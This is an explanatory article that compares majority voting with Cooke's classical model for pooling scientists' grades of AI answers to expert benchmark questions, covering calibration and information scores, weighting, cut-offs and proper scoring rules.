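# Cooke's classical model and majority agreement in scientists' grading of AI answers

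## How scientists' verdicts on AI answers are combined by majority

To test how well a language model answers scholarly questions, researchers often ask scientists to grade its answers. Each grader reads an answer in their own field and gives a verdict of correct or incorrect. Graders disagree, so a panel needs a rule for combining their verdicts. The usual rule is majority agreement, which accepts the verdict given by more than half of the graders and weights every grader equally.

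Risk analysts, who have long had to pool expert opinion on things nobody can yet measure, have another rule, the classical model developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke. It gives more weight to experts who do better on questions whose answers the analyst already knows. No published study appears to have tried it on scientists grading AI answers, so any case for using it there rests on the mathematics and on expert panels in other fields.

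### One question and five graders

*QUARCH* (Prakash, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 2,671 questions on computer architecture, includes a short C function that checks a list for duplicates. The function should take the same time whatever the list contains. Otherwise, an attacker can learn something about the contents by timing it, a leak called a timing side channel. The question is whether the function has this leak.

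A frontier model's answer was no, on the grounds that the loops run a fixed number of times, the memory accesses follow a fixed order, and the instruction that updates the result takes constant time. Those points are correct, but the conclusion is wrong. The code joins two tests with C's `&&` operator, which skips the second test whenever the first one fails, so the running time depends on how many elements match.

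If five computer architects grade that answer, three might check the loops and the instruction, find the reasoning sound and mark it correct, while the other two notice the `&&` and mark it incorrect. Under majority agreement, the wrong answer passes by three votes to two. One of the three might argue that a compiler may turn the `&&` into code that never skips anything, but the benchmark's answer key is based on how C itself evaluates the expression.

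Someone outside the field could hardly have graded this answer, because it is fluent and mostly true, and the error is in the one point it did not discuss. Mathematicians reported the same pattern in *First Proof Second Batch*, for which Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) asked 30 of them to referee AI-written solutions to ten research problems with unpublished proofs. The referees repeatedly found solutions that treated routine steps in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that do not contain the claimed result. Only a reader who knows which steps are hard would think to check them.

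Few people can grade expert-level AI answers, which keeps panels small. Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, put 67 questions about high-temperature superconductors to six AI systems from late 2024. Their panel had 12 experts, and they say that few people in the world could answer questions at that level.

### Why graders disagree

Some graders make mistakes, like the three architects above, but a good deal of disagreement has other sources, most obviously partly correct answers. Prakash and colleagues had a language model re-mark their benchmark with a category between correct and incorrect. It put 40% of GPT-4o's answers there, more than in either of the other categories. The share was still 18% for the much stronger GPT-5.2. Graders who must give a yes-or-no verdict have to decide how correct an answer must be to pass, and they set different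 thresholds.

Finer scales still leave borderline cases between grades. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, graders chose among six scores from 0 to 1, where 0.25 marked a fundamental logical failure and 0.9 a slip in exposition. The First Proof referees had four grades, and some still asked the editors where "minor revisions" ended and "major revisions" began. The editors suggested that referees ask whether they would trust a competent specialist's repair of the gap without checking it, but two careful people can answer that differently about the same proof.

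Graders can also disagree about omissions. One question to the superconductivity panel asked for the evidence that a quantum critical point, a phase transition at absolute zero, lies behind the behaviour of these materials. The panel listed ten findings that a full answer should include, and the best systems mentioned only a few. Every sentence in such an answer may be true, so whether the answer passes depends on whether the grader marks it down for what is missing.

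Scientists also disagree because they apply different standards. Huebscher, Mach and colleagues (2025) found in *CLINB*, a benchmark of climate questions, that raters ranked the answers to one question inconsistently, mostly because they prioritized different criteria. Some researchers want to keep such differences. In *There are significant differences among artificial intelligence large language models*, Álvarez-Martínez, Esteban and colleagues (2025) had 16 scientists score answers about extracting compounds from farm waste. They deliberately held no session to align the scientists' standards, so that the panel would reflect the range of views in the field. Agreement also depends on which part of an answer experts grade. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering calculations, pairs of experts agreed on 97% of final answers but only 88% of intermediate steps.

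### From several verdicts to one

The QuArch study combined experts' verdicts by majority. Prakash and colleagues drew 100 free-response questions at random and collected 925 responses from ten models. Eleven experts marked responses as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and the researchers then counted "partially correct" as incorrect. A third grader decided when the first two disagreed, which happened for 84 of the 925 responses, so the first two agreed 90.92% of the time. When they agreed, a third vote was unnecessary because it could not have changed the majority. Counting "partially correct" as incorrect affects the results, because the study's designers settled part of the verdict on partly right answers before anyone voted.

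The researchers used the human panel's verdicts to approve a language model as judge for the rest of the benchmark, because it matched the panel on 89.41% of responses, about as often as two humans match each other. Any mistakes the panel made were therefore part of the standard used to test the model.

Majority is not the only rule in use. *QEDBENCH* follows the same two-then-a-third procedure, but other projects treat a split as a warning:

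- *RMA* (2026), a paper on AI agents for research mathematics, reports a solution to one set of problems as correct only when every assigned expert says so, as incorrect only when every one rejects it, and otherwise as inconclusive.
- *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reuses the First Proof solutions and drops those on which the referees differed. After the removal of one weak system's work as well, 16 proofs remain, three of them correct.
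- Abouzaid and colleagues took no vote. An editorial board read the two or three referee reports on each solution and settled on a single verdict.
- For First Proof's third batch, in October 2026, a solution passed if its mean correctness score reached 0.5, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). The scale ran from −1 to 1, as *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) notes.

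Of these rules, only majority agreement would pass the side-channel answer. Its three votes of 1 and two of −1 average 0.2, so it fails under the third-batch rule. Under unanimity it is inconclusive, and the filter removes it from the data. An editorial board would read two reports pointing at the `&&` and could check the claim itself. However, the stricter rules leave unsettled or unused the cases that most needed a panel.

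### What agreement statistics measure

Studies usually report how far their graders agree and offer the figure as evidence that the verdicts are sound. Raw agreement flatters a panel, because two people ticking boxes at random also agree some of the time. Two statistics correct for this. Cohen's kappa, for two graders, is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that they actually reach:

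κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of graders, is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance.

In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) report an average kappa of 0.589 between two experts over 101 tasks. The graders were law and finance professionals who judged one criterion at a time, such as whether a response discusses a particular section of the tax code. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, that kappa would mean the experts agreed on about 79% of the criteria, which is modest for criteria that their writers had tried to make objective. The QuArch graders seem to have agreed more closely. Their final verdicts split 504 to 421, and if individual graders said "correct" at about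 that rate, chance agreement would be near 50% and kappa about 0.82.

Majority agreement can be high even when Krippendorff's alpha is low. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), seven specialists answered questions about 24 papers on a possible viral cause of breast cancer, with three specialists assigned to each paper. They were appraising the papers, not grading model answers. At least two of the three agreed on 310 of 336 multiple-choice items, or 92.26%, yet alpha was only 0.34. The researchers attributed the low alpha to the small number of raters, which gives one stray response a large effect, and devised their own measure.

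They have a point, since only four of the 336 items drew flatly contradictory assessments. But the 92% figure also makes agreement look stronger than it is. On a yes-or-no question, at least two of any three people must agree, so a panel of three would score 100% on this measure whatever its members knew. If they chose at random among four options, they would still score 62.5% on average.

Even a high kappa would not show that the graders were right. Suppose two graders each answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probability q and err independently. They then disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). Setting this equal to QuArch's disagreement rate of 84 in 925 gives q ≈ 0.95 or q ≈ 0.05, because two graders who are nearly always wrong agree as often as two who are nearly always right. The second solution is implausible for QuArch's experts, but the agreement rate cannot rule it out. It also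 cannot rule out the milder possibility that the graders share a few misconceptions.

The climate benchmark is a likely example of raters sharing a preference. Experts from a pool made up mostly of PhD students and postdocs compared answers in pairs, with three raters per pair, and ranked GPT-5 last of five sources. A group of senior researchers then repeated 72 of the comparisons on which those experts and an automatic judge had differed, and placed GPT-5 second. Huebscher and colleagues lean towards the explanation that the experts had grown used to Gemini's style while working with its drafts earlier in the project. The two groups' ratings of GPT-5 differ by 134 points, but the senior group's ratings have error margins of more than 100 points, and no answer key exists to settle which group was right. Still, if this explanation is correct, adding more raters from the same pool would only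 have made the panel surer of its preference.

### The argument for majority

Given all this, why count heads? The answer is a piece of probability that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century. Suppose that each of five graders is right with probability 0.7, and that one grader's error makes another's no more likely. The majority is right whenever three, four or five of them are right:

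- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- all five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

The sum is 0.837, so the majority verdict of five graders who are each wrong 30% of the time is wrong about 16% of the time. With nine such graders, the majority would be right 90% of the time. Nobody has to find out which graders are good, which is an advantage in fields where testing them would itself take up experts' time.

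By the same arithmetic, a majority is less accurate than a single grader when each grader's chance of being right is below one half. If that chance is 0.4, a majority of five is right with probability 0.317. Even competent graders can fall below one half on a particular answer when it contains an error that most specialists overlook.

The calculation also assumes that the graders are equally competent. If one grader on a panel is right 95% of the time and the other four are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 80% of the time. This is better than any of the four, but much worse than the best grader alone. Majority agreement provides no way to identify the best grader, so the panel can't use it to let that grader decide.

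Independence is the more fragile assumption. Abouzaid and colleagues told referees to make their own judgements and let them ask one another mathematical questions only for clarification, and the evaluators in *RMA* were told to work alone. Such rules stop graders from copying each other, but five graders who learned from the same textbooks may still overlook the same operator. In the extreme case, where all five always err together, the majority is right with probability 0.7, the same as for a single grader. How close real panels come to that extreme is an empirical question.

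Majority agreement also does not use graders' confidence or track records, though a panel could supply both. A grader who thinks an answer is 55% likely to be correct and one who thinks it is 99% likely both record the same verdict, "correct". Prakash and colleagues did ask their experts to rate how hard each question was to grade, from 1 to 5, but they used only the votes to determine the consensus. With two graders per response and a third for the 84 responses on which the first two disagreed, eleven people gave more than 1,900 verdicts, yet the most and the least reliable of them would still have one vote each on the next response. Giving more weight to graders who sided most often with the majority would not help much, since that again rewards agreement.

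Under Cooke's model, the analyst would test the graders before combining their judgments. The test would use seed answers, which are AI answers whose correctness the analyst knows and the graders do not. Graders would give the probability that each answer is correct instead of a yes or no. Each grader's results would determine how much that grader's opinion counts on the target answers, the ones the panel has to settle.

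## How the classical model scores and weights an expert

Cooke designed this test for uncertain quantities, such as the catch of a fishery or the rent of an office block, and the method is easiest to follow in that form. He developed it at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. He and two colleagues, Mendel and Thijs, first proposed scoring experts against known values in 1988 (Colson and Cooke 2018, *Expert Elicitation*), and he set out the full model in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. "Classical" refers to classical hypothesis testing, from which Cooke borrowed one of his two scores. Forty-five panels had answered seed questions for the model by 2006, on subjects from nuclear accidents to volcanoes (Cooke and Goossens 2008, *TU Delft expert judgment data base*).

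### Three numbers for each quantity

Colson and Cooke describe a typical application, a study that estimated what invasive species brought in by ships had cost the North American Great Lakes region. Nine experts answered 41 target questions, including how large the 2006 commercial fish catch would have been if those species had never arrived, which nobody can measure. The experts also answered 13 seed questions, such as how large the 2006 catch actually was. No official figure was available when they answered, but US government agencies published one later.

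For every quantity, seed or target, an expert gives three quantiles, her 5th, 50th (median) and 95th percentiles. If she gives 40, 50 and 60 for some percentage, she thinks the true figure has a 5% chance of being below 40, a 50% chance of being below 50 and a 95% chance of being below 60. She is therefore 90% sure that it lies between 40 and 60. Some studies also ask for the 25th and 75th percentiles.

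The three quantiles divide the possible values into four intervals. Whatever the quantity, the expert's probabilities for those intervals are the same:

p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

An analyst can therefore test one expert on pounds of fish and days of angling together, although the two have no common unit.

### The calibration score

The analyst counts how many of the true seed values fall in each interval. With 100 seeds, an expert whose probabilities are right should see about 5, 45, 45 and 5. Dividing the actual counts by the number of seeds, N, gives the observed shares s, and the analyst measures how far these are from p with the statistic

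2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where the sum runs over the four intervals. The statistic is zero when the shares match p exactly and grows as they move apart. If the expert's probabilities are right and the true values fall into the intervals independently, it approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. From that distribution the analyst reads off the probability that an expert with correct probabilities would, by bad luck alone, do at least this badly. This p-value is the calibration score.

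Colson and Cooke illustrate the idea with a simpler version. An expert who gives 90% ranges for ten quantities should expect one true value to fall outside its range. If her probabilities are right, the chance that three or more fall outside is 0.07, that four or more do is 0.01, and that five or more do is 0.002.

In the full version, suppose that an expert answers ten seed questions and the counts are 1, 4, 4 and 1. The shares are then 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, and the sum is

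2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.0444

Multiplying by 2N = 20 gives 0.89. A chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 0.89 with probability 0.83, so her calibration score is 0.83. This is the highest possible score on ten seeds, as Hanea and Nane (2021) point out in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, because a perfect match would need half a true value in each outer interval.

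A second expert has counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3. Six of the ten true values lie outside ranges that should have missed only one, which means that his ranges were much too narrow. The statistic is 15.0 and his calibration score is 0.0018. Other patterns of ten give scores between these, or lower:

| True values in the four intervals | Statistic | Calibration score | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
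| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 | nothing |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 | ranges perhaps too wide |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 3.0 | 0.39 | medians perhaps too high |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 | ranges much too narrow |
| 0, 10, 0, 0 | 16.0 | 0.001 | medians always too high |

Ten seed questions reveal overconfidence and consistent bias in one direction, but they are poor at detecting excessive caution. An expert whose ranges contain every true value can still get a calibration score of 0.55.

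The first two experts' scores differ by a factor of about 460. Since weights are proportional to calibration scores, the first expert would get 99.8% of the weight in a panel of two if they were otherwise equal. Gaps of this kind are common. In the Great Lakes study, the nine experts' calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion, although all nine had strong credentials.

Small gaps between scores mean much less. Hanea and Nane construct two experts who give identical 90% ranges for ten quantities and differ only in four of their medians, which one expert gets exactly right. The model counts a true value equal to the median as lying below it, so her counts become 1, 6, 2 and 1 and she scores 0.39, while the expert whose medians missed scores 0.83. Hanea and Nane conclude that analysts should treat both as well calibrated and ignore differences among scores above about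 0.05. That is sensible advice, but the weight formula uses the raw score, so the expert who was exactly right four times would get less than half the other's weight.

Luck affects an expert's weight even without such artefacts. When an expert's probabilities are exactly right and there are many seeds, her p-value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, as for any true hypothesis. Two such experts would therefore get different weights, and half the time one would get at least twice the weight of the other. In simulations from Cooke's *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (2013), an expert whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 60% of the time has a 14% chance of outscoring a perfectly calibrated expert on ten seeds.

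Cooke accepts this coarseness. In *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (2022), he calls ten seeds a compromise that spares the experts' time and still separates the very good from the very bad. He stresses that the p-value is meant to measure how well the data support an expert's probabilities, not to reject anyone. The chi-square approximation is also poor with so few seeds. In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) offer an alternative test whose distribution they can calculate exactly. Its drawback is that an expert who always guesses somewhat too low does no worse on it than one whose errors go both ways.

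### The information score

Calibration alone is a poor guide to which experts to trust, because a well-calibrated expert can still say almost nothing. An expert who estimates that 3% to 90% of a population has been exposed to some hazard will probably be right, but a colleague who says 5% to 10% and is right equally often is far more useful. The information score measures how concentrated an expert's probability is.

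Concentration can only be measured relative to another distribution, which the analyst chooses and Cooke calls the background measure. It is usually uniform, treating all values in some range as equally likely. For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, the analyst uses a log-uniform distribution, which is uniform on a logarithmic scale.

Either one needs end points. To find them, the analyst takes the smallest interval [L, U] that contains every expert's quantiles and, for a seed, the true value. The analyst then extends it at each end, normally by 10% of its length, to get the intrinsic range. For percentages, the range can instead be 0 to 100.

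Next, the analyst turns each expert's three quantiles into a full distribution by spreading the probability evenly within each of the four intervals. This adds as little as possible to what the expert said. If rᵢ is the share of the intrinsic range that interval i takes up, the information score for that quantity is

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

and the expert's overall score is the average over the seed quantities. An expert who gives quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 on a range from 0 to 100 has r = (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3) and a score of 0.55. Narrowing the answer to 40, 50 and 60 gives r = (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4) and a score of 1.15. As a rule of thumb, halving the distance between the outer quantiles doubles the score.

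The score depends on how an expert spreads her probability within her range as well as on the range's width. In an example from Hanea and Nane, an expert who answers 15, 17 and 75 also scores 1.15, although her 90% range is three times as long as the one from 40 to 60. She has put 45% of her probability between 15 and 17, which makes up for the long tail.

The model doesn't use the more familiar standard deviation because its value depends on the unit, so switching from metres to kilometres would change how much one quantity counted relative to another. The standard deviation also depends heavily on the far ends of the distribution, about which three quantiles give very little information.

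The information score doesn't depend on the true values, except that they play a small role in setting the intrinsic range. An expert can raise her score at will by placing her quantiles close together. Her score also depends on the other experts, because one expert with extreme answers stretches the range and raises everyone else's score. Information scores from different studies are therefore not strictly comparable.

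### Weights and the linear pool

An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, provided that her calibration score reaches a cut-off, written α:

weight = calibration score × information score, if calibration score ≥ α

weight = 0, otherwise

Information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of less than three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. Calibration therefore largely determines the weights, and information separates experts who are about equally well calibrated. Even if the second expert in the example above, whose ranges were much too narrow, had three times the first expert's information score, he would still have less than 1% of the weight.

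The analyst then combines the experts in a linear pool, which is a weighted average of their probability distributions. If expert e has weight wₑ and density fₑ for some target quantity, the pooled density is

f = Σ wₑ fₑ / Σ wₑ

Hanea and Nane illustrate the pool with three experts who disagree about a percentage. The experts' quantiles are (5, 15, 25), (40, 50, 60) and (70, 85, 90), and their weights are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. In the pool, the chance that the true value is 25 or less is 77%, mostly because the first expert puts it at 95%. With equal weights, it would be 33%.

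The pool averages the experts' distributions, not their quantiles. Its 95th percentile in this example is about 79, because the two experts with little weight still contribute some probability at high values. Averaging the three experts' 95th percentiles with the same weights would give 33.5, and a reader could not tell from that figure that two of the three experts thought the true value was almost certainly higher.

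Like each expert, the pool has quantiles for every seed quantity, so the analyst can score its calibration and information. The analyst can then compare different sets of weights, including equal weights, on the same seeds.

No theorem guarantees that weighting experts by the product of these two scores gives better answers than weighting them equally. Cooke and Goossens acknowledge this and think experience has to settle the question. Cooke compares combining experts to designing a bicycle, which has to obey Newton's laws but cannot be derived from them.

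The weights described so far are global, meaning that an expert has the same weight for every quantity. To compute item weights instead, the analyst replaces the average information score with the score for each quantity. An expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 on one target question and 30, 50 and 70 on another would count about half as much on the second before the analyst normalizes the weights, since her calibration score is the same for both. Item weights let experts reduce their influence on questions they know less about, but this helps only if they can tell which questions those are. Cooke reports anecdotal evidence that item weights do better as experts gain training in giving probabilities. In practice, analysts use global weights unless item weights perform markedly better on the seeds.

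### Where to put the cut-off

Cooke describes three ways to choose α. The analyst can set it low enough to include every expert, which gives the inclusive pool. The analyst can also use a conventional significance level, such as 0.05 or 0.01, to share the weight among experts with acceptable calibration. Most often, the analyst chooses the value that gives the pool the highest product of calibration and information on the seeds.

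Optimizing the cutoff α takes only a few trials because the pool changes only when α passes an expert's calibration score. A panel of nine therefore has at most nine different pools. The analyst starts with all the experts and drops them one at a time, worst calibrated first, until only the best calibrated is left, scoring the pool at each step.

The optimized combination often gives weight to only one or two experts. In the Great Lakes study, two of the nine experts had all the weight. Among 33 panels that Colson and Cooke reviewed, optimizing gave all the weight to a single expert in 15 panels with global weights and in 13 with item weights. In the database of Cooke and Goossens, one expert got all the weight in a 45-person panel on volcanic risk.

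The volcano panel also shows why this happens. Its best expert had a calibration score of 0.83, the maximum for ten seeds, so adding a colleague could not have improved the pool's calibration. It would usually have spread the pool's probability more widely and lowered its information score. Even when the best expert scores below the maximum, the next best may be so much worse calibrated that including both only dilutes the answer. Colson and Cooke think dilution is the more common reason, though sometimes only one member of the panel did well.

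Cooke argues that an expert with zero weight has not been rejected, since a smaller group already covers what she had to say. Hanea and Nane support this with a study of melting ice sheets, in which only two experts had weight in the optimized pool. When the analysts removed one of the unweighted experts from the panel, the pool's calibration score fell from 0.7 to 0.3, because her answers had helped to set the intrinsic ranges and so the shape of everyone else's distributions. But she influenced only the range, not the answer within it. If one expert receives all the weight, the panel has pooled little of its judgement, and the choice of that expert may rest on ten seed questions.

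The cut-off can also rule out a better pool. In a Dutch study of office rents, three portfolio managers and two risk analysts answered 16 seed questions. The managers' calibration scores were 0.33, 0.15 and 0.02. A pool of the first and third managers would have scored higher than the first alone or the first and second together. But any cut-off that included the third manager would also have included the second, who was better calibrated, so the first manager got all the weight.

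Ties cause a similar problem. Hanea and Nane report a panel in which three experts shared the highest possible calibration score on 13 seeds, 0.928. No cut-off could separate them, so all three went into the pool, which did worse than each of them alone. Leaving one of them out of the panel restored the score. The medians of two of the three were positively correlated, and Hanea and Nane suspect that the pattern of correlation caused the drop, though they say nobody yet understands how.

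Given such cases, an analyst could drop the formula and search for the weights that give the pool the best score. When Cooke and Goossens tried this on real data, the weights bore little relation to how well the individual experts had done, so an expert's influence would have looked arbitrary. Experts would also have had a reason to distort their answers to influence the result. The classical model restricts the weights largely to prevent this.

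### Why Cooke scores a whole set of answers

Scoring rules encouraged forecasters to be honest long before the classical model existed. A scoring rule gives a forecaster points that depend on her stated probability and on what happens. It is strictly proper if she can maximize her expected points only by stating what she believes. Cooke advises strongly against weighting experts by scoring each answer with such a rule and adding up the points, although this is the obvious method.

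In his simplest example, an expert says that a coin has a one-half chance of landing heads on each of 100 tosses. Under the standard rules, she gets the same points for heads as for tails, so her total is the same whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times. Yet 100 heads would be overwhelming evidence that she was wrong.

His other example has two forecasters who each give a probability of rain for 1,000 days. Both use ten different probabilities, 100 times each. The table has the number of rainy days that followed, as given by Cooke:

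| Stated chance of rain | 5% | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% | 55% | 65% | 75% | 85% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy days, forecaster A | 5 | 15 | 25 | 35 | 45 | 55 | 65 | 75 | 85 | 95 |
| Rainy days, forecaster B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated. Forecaster B is badly calibrated, since it never rained on days when he gave a 45% chance of rain and always rained on days when he gave 55%. The quadratic rule awards 1 − 2(1 − r)² points, where r is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. On average, A earns 0.665 and B earns 0.835, so the worse-calibrated forecaster scores higher.

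B wins because the quadratic score combines calibration with resolution, the ability to separate the days into groups with very different outcomes. B separates wet days from dry ones perfectly, which outweighs his poor calibration. The choice of rule makes little difference. Nane and Cooke repeat the comparison with one rainy day in 100 in B's lower groups and 99 in his upper groups. He still wins on both the Brier score, a version of the quadratic score in which lower is better (0.18 against 0.34), and the logarithmic score (−0.32 against −0.50). The two would tie on the Brier score only if B's groups had 17 and 83 rainy days in 100.

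Cooke takes the example as proof that such scores are unfit for weighting experts, and he pities anyone who bases decisions on B's forecasts. For many decisions, though, B is the better forecaster. Suppose that someone takes an umbrella whenever the stated chance of rain exceeds 50%. They are caught in the rain without it on 125 days if they follow A, and never if they follow B. Whatever the threshold, they carry the umbrella equally often with either forecaster but are caught without it on fewer days with B. At a threshold of 90%, for instance, they are caught on 405 days with A and 400 with B.

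B's forecasts harm users who need the probability itself. An insurer who priced rain cover from them would collect premiums for rain that never came when B said 45%, and would lose heavily when he said 55%. Risk analysts often need accurate probabilities too, because they feed experts' probabilities into larger models, so it makes sense for them to put calibration first. Someone who has to accept or reject AI answers is more like the person with the umbrella.

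Cooke's solution is to score the whole set of answers at once, using what he calls a scoring rule for average probabilities. Suppose an expert has beliefs about n quantities, each of which will fall into one of several intervals. Her average probability for interval i is

πᵢ = (1/n) × (the sum, over all n quantities, of her probability that the quantity falls in interval i)

The calibration score compares the probabilities an expert states with the shares s of true values that fall in each interval. A scoring rule of this kind is strictly proper if the expert can maximize her expected score only by stating π, the probabilities she believes. In the coin example, the expert scores 1 after 50 heads and practically zero after 100. For yes-or-no events, such as rain or the correctness of an answer, the model has a separate form in which experts give probabilities instead of quantiles.

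### In what sense the weights reward honesty

Cooke and Goossens explain the claim with a thought experiment. An expert gives quantiles for a large number of quantities and then learns how the analyst will score them. She may relabel them, for example by calling her 5th percentile her 10th. To maximize her expected weight, she will choose the labels that match her true beliefs. An expert who privately thinks her ranges have only a 70% chance of containing the true value gains nothing in the long run by calling them 90% ranges.

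The cut-off is essential to this result. Without one, an expert might try to make up for poor calibration with extremely narrow ranges, since the information score has no upper limit. With any fixed cut-off and enough seeds, an expert whose probabilities are wrong on average will score below the cut-off on calibration and get no weight, however narrow her ranges. The cut-off must be above zero, but the theory doesn't determine its value. An analyst who sees the results and then lowers the cut-off until everyone is included loses the guarantee, as Cooke acknowledges.

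The guarantee holds only in the long run, and ten seeds are too few for that. It also applies to averages, so an expert can get a perfect calibration score without believing any of her answers. Suppose she knows almost nothing about 20 seed quantities but can tell an absurd value from a possible one. On nine of them, she sets her 5th percentile absurdly low and her median absurdly high, so the true value is certain to lie between them. On another nine, she sets her median absurdly low and her 95th percentile absurdly high. On one of the last two, she sets all three quantiles far above any possible value, and on the other, far below. Her counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1, so her average probabilities are exactly right and her calibration score is 1.

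An analyst who asked the expert for her reasons would notice the trick at once, and Cooke and Goossens say their studies always record the experts' reasoning. But the formula alone would not catch it. Nane and Cooke also point out that "rewarding honesty is not the same as rewarding quality", so even an honest expert may not be a good one.

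## What graders must state in place of a verdict

Graders who only mark answers correct or incorrect don't state probabilities, which the classical model requires. An analyst who wants to use the model must ask them instead for the probability that each answer is correct, or for quantiles of a quantity such as the number of errors in an answer.

### Why a bare verdict has no calibration score

Suppose a grader marks 20 seed answers correct and 16 of them are. If she was certain about all 20, she was overconfident, but if she thought each had an 80% chance of being correct, her probabilities matched the results exactly. The analyst can learn from her verdicts how accurate she is, which is enough to weight her vote, but not whether she knows how accurate she is.

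No single probability can stand in for every grader's verdict of "correct". If "correct" means a probability of 1, one mistake makes the statistic behind the calibration score infinite and the score zero, so one mistake in 100 answers counts the same as 50. If it means 0.6, a grader who is right 95% of the time gets a far worse calibration score than one who is right 60% of the time.

In *Expert judgement*, Goossens and Cooke similarly object to asking experts for a single best guess at an unknown quantity. Such guesses are quick to collect, but they don't indicate how far they might be from the true value.

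### A probability for each answer

The smallest change is to have graders read and check the answers as before, but write a probability such as 0.9 where they would have written "correct". The three architects who passed the side-channel answer might have given it 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and the two who noticed the `&&` might have given it 0.05 each. The average is 0.46, so even with equal weighting the panel would have rated the answer slightly more likely to be wrong than right, although a majority accepted it.

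A grader's probability that an answer is correct is meaningful only if "correct" is sharply defined. Goossens and Cooke distinguish uncertainty, which an observation can remove, from ambiguity, which people remove by agreeing on what words mean. A grader who writes 0.6 because she can't tell whether a key step holds is uncertain, but one who writes 0.6 because the conclusion is right and half the evidence is missing is rating the answer's quality. The second grader may know everything about the answer and still get a poor calibration score, because every seed counts as either correct or incorrect. The analyst therefore has to tell the graders in advance whether partly correct answers pass.

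Graders also have to make fine distinctions. *Calibrating experts’ probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions* (Hanea and Nane, 2019) uses data from 150 people who forecast geopolitical events, such as whether Turkey would release an imprisoned Kurdish leader by a given date. The forecasters first thought of reasons why the probability might be low, then of reasons why it might be high, and then gave a best estimate. They also gave lower and upper bounds. These were very rarely 0.1 apart, so Hanea and Nane infer that people would be fairly uncomfortable sorting events into bins of that width. The same three steps would suit graders, because the first makes them look for faults in a fluent answer before they choose a number.

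### Quantiles for a number

The alternative is to ask graders for their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for a quantity, which lets the analyst use the original method unchanged. How well this works depends on the quantity.

Rubric scores are a poor fit for the classical model, although many graders already use them. The analyst needs true values for the seeds, and the true value of a rubric score is usually another panel's opinion. Many rubrics are also too coarse. On a six-point scale like the one for proofs in *QEDBENCH*, a grader who is fairly sure of the score can hardly give three different quantiles.

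The number of factual errors is more objective, but most answers contain only a few, and quantiles suit continuous quantities better than small counts. In their 2021 chapter, Hanea and Nane describe an expert who is asked how many of ten coral reefs will become diseased. If her median is one, the only lower whole number she can give for her 5th percentile is zero, which implies a 5% chance of a negative number of diseased reefs.

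Ties with a quantile can severely lower a grader's calibration score even when her beliefs are correct. Suppose she knows that an answer has no errors with probability 0.3, one with probability 0.3, two with probability 0.2, three with probability 0.15 and more than three with probability 0.05. Her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles are then 0, 1 and 3. Since a tie with a quantile counts as lying below it, every error-free answer falls in her lowest interval, which should contain only 5% of answers. If 20 seeds turn out exactly as she expects, the counts in her four intervals are 6, 6, 7 and 1, whereas the expected counts under the model are 1, 9, 9 and 1. This gives a statistic of 13.1 and a calibration score of 0.004.

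The share of a batch that is correct fits the method much better. A grader might read 50 answers and say she is 90% sure that between 60% and 85% of them are correct. In a batch that large, the share is nearly continuous, and the analyst can use 0 to 100 as the range. The problem recurs only near 0% and 100%. A grader who thinks a strong AI model may get everything right will want to set her 95th percentile at 100%, but the classical model doesn't allow a quantile to equal the upper limit. Hanea and Nane say that analysts usually alter such answers by a tiny amount, such as 10⁻⁸. If the analyst subtracts 10⁻⁸ percentage points here, the interval above her 95th percentile adds 0.05 × ln(0.05/10⁻¹⁰) = 1.0 to her information score for that batch. By comparison, a grader who gives 40%, 50% and 60% as her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles gets a total information score of only 1.15.

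Each batch is only one seed, so ten seeds from batches of 50 require 500 answers whose correctness the analyst already knows. A more basic drawback is that a grader could correctly estimate that 80% of a batch is right without knowing which answers those are.

Hanea and Nane advise using exactly the same format for seed and target questions, since skill at one kind of task may not carry over to another. In a couple of studies they cite, experts who were better at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how the quantities depended on one another. An analyst following this advice would not take weights that graders earned on batches and apply them to single answers.

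Graders can state what share of a batch of answers is correct if the panel has to estimate how often an AI model is right, and this leaves Cooke's original method unchanged. They must state probabilities instead when the panel has to accept or reject individual answers, which requires the other form of Cooke's model.

### The form for yes-or-no events

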